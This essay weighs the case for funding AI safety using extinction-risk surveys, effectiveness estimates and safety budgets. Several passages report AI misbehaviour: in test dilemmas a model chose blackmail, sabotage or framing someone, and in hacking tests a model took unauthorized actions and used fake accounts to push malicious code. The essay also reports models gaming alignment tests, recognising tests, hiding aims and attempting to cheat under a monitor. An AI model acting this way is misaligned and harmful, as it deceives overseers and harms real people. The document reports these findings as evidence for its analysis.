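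Defenders of thresholds can best reply as Pruss does, by judging the policy of giving instead of the individual gift. This also distinguishes the donors from Pascal. If a million people gave the mugger their wallets, the chance that the mugger had the magic and would use it as promised would still be one in 10 quadrillion. The donors' chances add up because each gift pays for more research. They would not add up if all the gifts went to one approach that turned out to be useless, which is a reason to fund several.

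Someone may still object that a donor controls only one gift. Monton argues that people live only once, so they may never see a long shot succeed. This is reasonable for someone gambling with their own life savings. It is less convincing for charity, where the aim is to help other people and it doesn't matter whose gift succeeds. The same reasoning would also discourage most people from voting, since a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election.

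### Present lives and future lives

The number of lives at stake limits how small a probability can justify a gift. A $10,000 gift for malaria nets saves about 2.5 lives. To save more lives in expectation, a $10,000 gift to AI safety must have a chance of preventing extinction greater than 2.5 divided by the number of lives at stake.

| Lives that count | Chance needed for a $10,000 gift |
|---|---|
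| 340 million Americans | 1 in 136 million |
| 8 billion people alive today | 1 in 3.2 billion |
| 10^13 future people | 1 in 4 trillion |
| 10^55 future people | 1 in 4 × 10^54 |

An argument based only on people alive today can't be fanatical in Wilkinson's sense, because the number of lives at stake can't exceed 8 billion. If the chance that the research saves them is much below one in 3.2 billion, the donor should buy nets instead. The donor still needs evidence that the chance is that high, and a plausible estimate could be above or below the threshold.

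An argument based on 10^55 future people has no such check in practice. A gift would have a higher expected value than the nets even if its chance of preventing extinction were one in 10^50, and no conceivable evidence could distinguish that chance from zero, or from an equal chance of causing extinction. The mugging, the optimizer's curse and Thorstad's limits all apply fully to this argument.

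## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

Jones starts from a 1% chance of extinction over about ten years, and Gan starts from a 75% chance of losing control of AI if it develops at full speed. There are no past cases, so the evidence for such figures is mostly the estimates that AI researchers, forecasters and others give when asked, which range from almost zero to near certainty.

### Surveys of AI researchers

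*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Participants received one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The averages for two of the questions come from the paper's 2024 preprint.

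| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the question about control got the highest answers. The median exaggerates the effect of the wording because many people answer in round numbers. The share answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

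The gap between median and mean matters more for a budget. Expected losses are proportional to the probability, so a planner who thought every respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean, which is about three times the median for two of the questions. But the mean depends heavily on a minority who gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%.

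The researchers also considered AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, and their mean was 9%. In a similar survey in 2019, the median was 2%. About 70% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

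AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought experts together with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading one another.

The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts, 2% among nuclear and biological experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. These groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.5% to 10%.

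After months of argument changed few minds, the institute tried a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Many of their disagreements came from broader views of how the world works, which a few weeks of discussion about AI was unlikely to change.

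The institute's newest figures come from LEAP, a panel that it surveys repeatedly. Economists made up 60 of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios.

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
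|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some panelists expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws before anything this deadly happened. The threshold is well short of extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Reading the panel's figures as chances of extinction would therefore overstate that risk several times over.

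### Converting to a ten-year risk

A forecast for 2100 has to be converted before anyone can compare it with Jones's 1%. If the risk is the same every year and the chance over *T* years is *P*, then

ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(10/*T*).

A 5% risk over a century becomes 0.5% over ten years if it is spread evenly. But the danger from AI may be concentrated in the near future, so the last column below is based on the assumption that half of the total risk falls in the first ten years.

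| Who gave the estimate | Original estimate | Ten-year risk, if constant | Ten-year risk, if half comes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% within 100 years | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Concerned experts in the follow-up | 20% by 2100 | 3% | 10% |

The choice of assumption changes the result by a factor of three to five. Using the 2026 panel's estimates takes less guesswork because the panel gave figures for both 2030 and 2050. If the risk is constant between those dates, the chance of the panel's less severe catastrophe over the ten years to the end of 2036 is about 0.4% with slow progress and 2.2% with rapid progress.

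Combining the two scenarios requires an estimate of how likely each is. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch report, gave 23% for rapid progress, 28% for slow progress and the rest for something in between. The institute later corrected its description of these figures, which were the experts' predictions of how other panelists would answer. If the figures are still used as rough probabilities, they imply a ten-year risk of between 0.8% and 1.7%.

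### Who answers and what they think the question means

Estimates can depend more on who chooses to answer than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event that used almost the same question as Grace and colleagues. The median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

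Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a similar worry about the survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but alarmed researchers within each group could still have been more likely to respond.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them, so familiarity with the research doesn't settle whose estimates are more accurate.

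O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what one thing worries them most. Only 3% named existential risk. This is evidence about researchers' priorities but little evidence about how probable they think extinction is, since someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The result is therefore compatible with those from Grace and colleagues.

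Polls of the public are even harder to convert into a number. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the answer was 35%, even though anything that destroyed humanity would also meet that much lower threshold. The samples and time limits differed, but some people evidently say "somewhat likely" when they mean a chance of 50% or less.

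Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median estimate of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. He concluded that their answers probably reflect published surveys and other human writing in their training data. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence for narrowing the range.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use such estimates at all. They consider three ways to justify a probability.

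One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. Extinction caused by AI has no similar cases, and some argue that the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution tells us nothing about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help much. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low risk, but for today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

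One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids when they extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves judgment, which people might trust from someone with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from an ordinary record whether someone is good at judging tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never answers below 1%. If the two predict different sets of events, it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts to be confident that the first will score better under a common scoring rule.

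That number overstates the difficulty. About 100,000 questions are enough if both forecasters answer the same ones, and about 1,000 are enough if all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%. An institute could collect that many over time. But only events unlike AI extinction would have known outcomes, so good scores on them would be weak evidence of skill at predicting AI extinction.

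Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of zero if the event then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to aim high. If policymakers must use a number, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the superforecasters' to the experts', because generalists have done better in past research. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. So far, short-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

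Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that nobody can be confident restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

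Doing nothing also relies on an estimate, even if no one writes it down. Suppose a $10 billion program would remove 1% of the United States' extinction risk from AI. With 340 million Americans and a value of a statistical life of $10 million, the program is worth its cost if the risk is above about one in 3,400. A government that rejects the program as not worth the money is acting as if the risk is lower than that, or as if the program would remove less than 1% of it.

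The unreliability of survey estimates is a strong reason not to treat any survey median as a measurement. It is also a good reason to require more evidence than a survey before banning products or halting research, because those policies restrict people's freedom and burden some people far more than others. It is a much weaker reason to reject modest spending that would be worthwhile across most of the plausible range of probabilities.

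Another reader of the essay pointed out that a forecast of what will happen already allows for the precautions people will take. If astronomers were sure of deflecting every dangerous asteroid, they would forecast almost no risk, but deflection would still be worth paying for. Deciding on additional AI safety spending requires an estimate of the risk without that spending. Forecasters who expect spending to grow will give a figure that is too low for this purpose.

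### Individual opinions in 2026

Several researchers have given much higher figures than the surveys. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

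*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Informed skeptics give equally extreme estimates at the low end. LeCun's is below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). When the head of the Federal Trade Commission called a 15% estimate optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that an optimistic estimate would be about a thousand times lower, which implies a figure near 0.015%.

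People inside AI companies may know things that outsiders don't, but readers can't learn those things from a percentage alone. These estimates are opinions, useful mainly as evidence that some people who know the field give very high estimates and others give very low ones.

### Three working values

The funding calculations use three values for the chance that AI kills everyone or nearly everyone within ten years if safety spending stays at its present level.

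The low value is 0.1%. It lies between the superforecasters' two ten-year figures, 0.05% and 0.2%.

The middle value is 1%. The AI researchers' median implies 0.5% if the risk is constant and 2.5% if half of it comes early, while the tournament's AI experts imply 0.4% and 1.5%. The researchers' figure includes disempowerment that people might survive, which is a reason to stay toward the bottom of their range. The 2026 panel's combined figure is also close to 1%, though for a less deadly event. Jones uses 1% as well, and Ord's 10% for the century implies about the same.

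The high value is 10%. It corresponds to the concerned experts' 20% by 2100 if half of that risk comes in the first ten years, and it is close to the lower limit of Hubinger's estimate.

The three values are not equally likely, and no survey shows how much weight each deserves. Their simple average is 3.7%, but nine tenths of that comes from the high value, so the average mostly reflects the decision to include 10%. Calculating a separate budget for each value is more informative. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.01%, near the skeptics' figures, can divide the benefits at the low value by ten.

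## How much risk safety spending removes

Anyone setting a budget for AI safety can look up the value of a statistical life (VSL) and at least consult surveys about the probability of catastrophe. No comparable source exists for the effectiveness of spending, meaning how much a given sum reduces the probability of catastrophe, so the published calculations assume a value for it. Effectiveness is also the only input that could be zero or negative, because some safety work may achieve nothing and some may hasten dangerous AI. If it is zero, no spending is justified, even when the chance of extinction is 10%.

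### Two guesses twenty times apart

In the baseline of Jones, safety spending could remove half of a 1% extinction risk, and one year's GDP removes half of that half. At the start of the curve, the risk falls by

0.5% × ln 2 = 0.35 percentage points per year's GDP.

At $85,000 per person and 340 million people, a year's GDP is $28.9 trillion, or 28,900 times $1 billion. The first $1 billion therefore lowers the chance of extinction by 0.35 percentage points divided by 28,900, or about 1.2 in 10 million.

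Shulman and Thornley assume a fall of 0.1 percentage points for $400 billion, or 2.5 in a million for each $1 billion, about 20 times Jones's figure. (The gap is nearer 30 if Jones's curve is averaged over the whole first year's GDP.)

| | Jones's baseline | Shulman and Thornley's package |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Human extinction | At least 5 billion deaths |
| Starting risk over about ten years | 1% | 1.85% |
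| Fall in risk per $1 billion | 1.2 in 10 million | 2.5 in a million |
| Share of the starting risk that $1 billion removes | 0.0012% | 0.014% |

Part of the gap arises because Shulman and Thornley start with nearly twice the risk. They count pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and include disasters that leave survivors. As a share of the starting risk, the gap is still elevenfold. Jones's curve would begin at their rate only if removing half of the mitigable risk cost $1.4 trillion instead of $28.9 trillion.

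At a VSL of $10 million, safety spending breaks even if each $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.9 in 10 million. Jones's guess is less than half of that. Shulman and Thornley's is more than eight times the break-even figure, or nearly five times after allowing for the Americans who would survive, but it is an average for a package that mostly deals with biology.

### What asteroid detection achieved

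Astronomers can say much more precisely what their spending achieved. The $70 million survey that Thorstad cites found about 95% of the roughly 920 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer across, and none of those will hit Earth in the next century. Before the survey, the estimated chance of such an impact was about one in 6,000 per century. Only the undiscovered 5% still pose a threat, so the estimate has fallen to about one in 120,000.

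The asteroid survey lowered the estimated risk without changing any asteroid's path, because astronomers now know that the ones they found will miss Earth. If one had been on a collision course, the estimate would have risen, and the benefit would have been years of warning in which to deflect it.

Returns also diminished. Finding half of the remaining asteroids would lower the chance of an impact by one in 240,000, about a fortieth of the reduction that the first $70 million achieved. Chevalier's rougher figures for all US asteroid defense are $3 billion to halve the risk. They imply a reduction of 4 in a million per $1 billion, slightly better than Shulman and Thornley's package.

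Even for asteroids, estimating how much the survey reduced extinction risk takes judgment, because a kilometer-wide asteroid would probably leave many survivors. If one impact in a million would cause extinction, as Thorstad assumes, the survey lowered the risk of extinction by only 1.6 in 10 billion a century. If one in 1,000 would, the survey lowered it by 1.6 in 10 million. For AI, researchers have to guess both the chance of the dangerous event and its consequences. They also study systems that change every few months and may behave differently when they recognize a test.

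### What alignment training does to test scores

The most direct evidence on AI comes from experiments that measure how often a model misbehaves before and after alignment training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. They then tried several kinds of extra training.

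| Extra training | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations matched the best result with 1/28 as much material and also improved the model's behavior on a broader audit. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

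Serious failures continued even though Anthropic had used the better methods in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 up to May 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes hacking tests of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model had internet access and no cyber safeguards, and in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

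Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

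*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model in which a trainer can correct an agent only in some situations. The agent obeys its training there and follows its own preferences elsewhere, but training also shifts those preferences. A trainer who knows how preferences can shift does best to overcorrect, because this improves behavior in the situations training can't reach. If any pattern of preferences is possible, overcorrecting no longer has this benefit, and training's only value is its effect in the situations it covers.

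### Why a better score is not a lower risk

A fall from 22% to 1% is a 95% cut in measured misbehavior. For several reasons, that percentage can't be applied to the probability of catastrophe.

Catastrophe may have different causes from misbehavior on tests. Suppose most failures on a test come from ordinary gaps in training, while there is a separate 1% chance that a future model hides its real aims until it can act on them. That model would pass the test with or without the extra training. The training could therefore cut the failure rate from 22% to 1% and leave the 1% chance of catastrophe unchanged.

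How much a safety improvement lowers the chance of catastrophe also depends on the number of opportunities for one. Suppose AI systems face 100 million situations, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading them to cause a catastrophe. Cutting that rate by 95% lowers the expected number of catastrophes from 100 to 5, but the chance of at least one is still 99.3%. If the expected number had started at 0.01, the same cut would lower the chance from 1% to 0.05%.

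Test results are also a small part of any serious argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends its misalignment rating with eight main claims, including that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The alignment assessment is one of four arguments for the latter claim. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

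METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

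If the risk is low because AI capabilities are limited, the absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that safety spending works. That protection is weakening as capabilities improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such automation.

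ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. The risk might have risen further without the year's safety work, so the higher rating doesn't show that the work failed. Measuring the work's effect would require a comparison with equally capable models that had received less of it, and even that would measure the models' behavior, not the chance of catastrophe.

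### How quickly returns diminish

In Jones's baseline, risk falls almost linearly over the first few hundred billion dollars of spending, so the hundredth billion lowers it almost as much as the first. In many models of research, returns diminish much faster. In a logarithmic model, each doubling of total spending lowers the risk by the same amount, so each further reduction of that size costs twice as much as the last.

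Jones's rough estimate, which comes before the baseline curve, behaves almost like this. Jones assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current value. At that minimum rate, each doubling of spending removes about 0.7% of the remaining risk. The table applies this rate to an extinction risk of 1%.

| Total already spent over the decade | Fall in risk from the next $1 billion |
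|---|---|
| $1 billion | 69 in a million |
| $10 billion | 9.5 in a million |
| $100 billion | 1 in a million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 in a million |

On these numbers, each additional $1 billion is worth spending until the total reaches about $340 billion. The effect in the top row is nearly 600 times that of the first $1 billion on the baseline curve, although Jones's paper presents both assumptions as plausible. The shape of the curve at low spending therefore matters even more than the twentyfold gap with Shulman and Thornley, but there are no data on that shape.

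One reason to expect a steep decline is that good projects need people to find and run them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expects that to exceed $1 billion soon. At $1 billion, each would be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million a year. Grantmakers also recruit founders and design new projects, in addition to judging applications, so a sudden increase in money could make their decisions worse.

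Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at the large US funder Open Philanthropy, described the same shortage in an earlier online comment. He said a lack of staff had held back the funder's grants for technical safety research, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. When the funder looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to be funded.

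If output is proportional to the square root of money multiplied by the square root of skilled staff, quadrupling the money without adding staff only doubles the output. Gan assumes a similar square-root relationship for safety compute. But funders can ease a staff shortage over time by training grantmakers and paying researchers to move from other fields, so $1 billion a year should achieve more than $5 billion all at once.

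Automated research could also loosen the limit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. It searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the result to improve the next attempt. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score.

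On deception, the automated researcher closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six experienced human researchers. The comparison favors Claude because it made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the humans could not revise their methods after seeing results. Still, 150 half-hour attempts use only 75 hours of chip time, which would rent for a few hundred dollars at a few dollars an hour, plus the cost of running Claude. Anthropic also had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

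This is good evidence that money can now replace scarce researchers on problems with a clear score, but weaker evidence about preventing catastrophe, because nobody may know how to score the failures that matter most. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems without a clear score, since people may not notice their mistakes. Even on problems with clear scores, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

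Early spending can also have increasing returns when a field is small relative to its task, because the first few organizations train staff and build tools that later ones use. Hazell argues that grantmakers have a strong record of starting valuable organizations that would not otherwise exist. Grantmakers are not neutral judges of their own record, but this mechanism for increasing returns is plausible. It would make the first billions more valuable than Jones's baseline implies, but it doesn't support spending several percent of GDP.

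The value of extra money also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) uses a scale by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as manageable as building a steam engine, as demanding as the Apollo program, or as hard as the great open problems of mathematics. Extra spending will remove little risk if alignment is easy, because companies will mostly solve it anyway, or if it is nearly impossible, because no affordable budget will help.

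Extra money matters most in the middle case, where alignment is like the Apollo program. Suppose this case has a one-in-ten chance of being true, that $100 billion would then lower extinction risk by 0.25 percentage points, and that the money would achieve nothing in any other case. The expected reduction is then 2.5 in a million per $1 billion, which equals Shulman and Thornley's figure.

### When safety research speeds up AI

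Some critics object that safety research can increase the danger it is meant to reduce, because it can also make AI systems more capable. The standard example of such a "capability spillover" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and it then made chatbots such as ChatGPT much more useful and easier to sell.

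Suppose a project directly lowers the extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points but makes dangerous systems arrive a month earlier. If everyone else's safety work during that month would have lowered the risk by 0.02 points, the project increases the risk overall. If the systems arrive only a week earlier, the loss is about 0.005 points, so about half the benefit remains.

One safety project probably wouldn't bring dangerous AI systems forward by a month, but the whole field could. If new safety work adds 5% to all AI research, and half of it advances capabilities as much as ordinary research does, progress speeds up by about 2.5%. Dangerous systems that were five years away would then arrive about six weeks sooner. The effect would be smaller if companies would have made the same discoveries anyway.

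The objection that safety research also advances capabilities is much weaker when a company moves existing staff and compute from capabilities to safety. Even if half of their work still advances capabilities, the other half no longer does, so AI progress slows. Spillovers are mainly a concern when new money brings additional people and chips into AI research.

Spillovers into AI capabilities also vary by type of work. Better vaccines and stronger security for AI companies do almost nothing to make models more capable. Training that makes an AI agent more dependable also makes it more valuable to customers, and a system that can automate alignment research can probably automate some capabilities research too. A funder worried about spillovers can favor defenses and independent testing, and require stronger evidence of a direct safety benefit before funding research that would also improve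 a company's products.

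## What is spent on AI safety now

If returns to safety work diminish, the value of another $1 billion depends on how much people already spend on it. Nobody publishes a total. The best available account combines a few public budgets, rough estimates of donations and one company's estimate for a single week. It gives a range of $1.4 billion to $10 billion for 2026, mostly in computing power that AI companies use themselves.

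### What counts as safety spending

Much of the range in spending estimates comes from how they define safety. A narrow count includes only work aimed at catastrophes, such as research on whether a model is hiding its aims, or tests of whether it could help someone make a weapon. A middle count includes whatever a company labels as safety research. A broad count adds salaries, research that makes models both safer and more capable, and the systems that screen a model's everyday use.

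Those screening systems can be large. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by its AI agents and blocked about 0.002% of them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Most of the blocked actions were probably far from catastrophic, but the same systems might one day stop a catastrophic action.

Some published figures also cover money already spent, while others cover money only pledged or are projections that depend on events such as a company's shares going on sale.

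### Governments

Britain has the largest public body dedicated to AI safety. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lists its funding as £66 million a year, or about $88 million. The institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. That sum includes $7.5 million from OpenAI and contributions from other companies, charities and governments, so it can't simply be added to the institute's budget.

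The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the closest American equivalent, gets around $10 million a year from Congress. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and in 2025 the EU's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help assessing AI risks. Together these bodies spend a little over $100 million a year. Research councils and defense agencies also fund work that a broad definition would include, so the broad count uses $200 million.

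### Donors

Julian Hazell, who makes AI safety grants, estimates that grantmakers in the field direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year and may soon pass $1 billion. This is the most useful figure for donations, though it does not come from an audit.

The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). A grant like this can pay for several years of work, so counting both the full grant in the year it was awarded and Redwood's spending in later years would count the same money twice.

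Much more money may become available. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion for health research and what it calls AI resilience. It set no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Stan notes that this figure is a modeled projection, and it covers giving to all causes. If 1% of that money went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, and 5% would be $2 billion.

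The listings won't produce that money at once. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, lists 825 million shares on offer, of which existing shareholders planned to sell only 23.6 million. At the expected price of $70 to $78, they would receive at most $1.8 billion, and the rest of the proceeds would go to the company. Most of the donors' wealth would remain in shares, so their giving would rise and fall with the value of the companies that safety groups are supposed to scrutinize.

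The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic recorded about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations in the third quarter of 2026. The figure does not separate AI safety from other causes, and the same money will appear again as a donor's grant when a charity later spends it.

In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, put its funding at nearly $3 billion. If Hazell is right, that is several times what donors give in a year, so the total must cover several years, include money promised but not yet paid, or both. The movement's funding also differs from spending on safety work, because it can include advocacy and recruitment and leave out most of what companies spend. The figure may be a fair measure of the movement's resources, but it can't be used as a yearly budget for preventing catastrophes.

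### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic is the only leading company that has estimated how much of its research compute goes to safety. It published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that Anthropic chose to report compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

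The 6% covers only July 13 to 20, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. Ordinary accounting could not have produced a better figure, because Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and does not assess its use job by job. The company says it will have independent evaluators check such figures.

The 6% probably understates everything Anthropic does for safety. According to IT之家, the company left out work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute used to run its safety classifiers, which screen for harmful use. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. A safety team could therefore employ a fifth of a company's researchers but use only a twentieth of its chips.

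Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures, so only the 6% is clear enough to use. IT之家 describes the 12% as safety's share of the research that AI systems carry out themselves, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute that those systems use.

Turning it into dollars takes two more steps. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Sacra. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $28.7 billion. The other step is research's share of that total. Gan cites an estimate of about 60% for 2025. From the company's registration statement, Gan also calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more covers research, but also internal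 use and free users. Using 60% and 73% gives

6% × 60% × $28.7 billion = $1.0 billion, and

6% × 73% × $28.7 billion = $1.3 billion.

Safety research therefore takes roughly 4% of Anthropic's total compute. This estimate assumes that one week in July was typical of the year, which nobody outside the company can check. It also assumes that every dollar bought the same amount of compute, although Anthropic paid unusually high prices for $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter.

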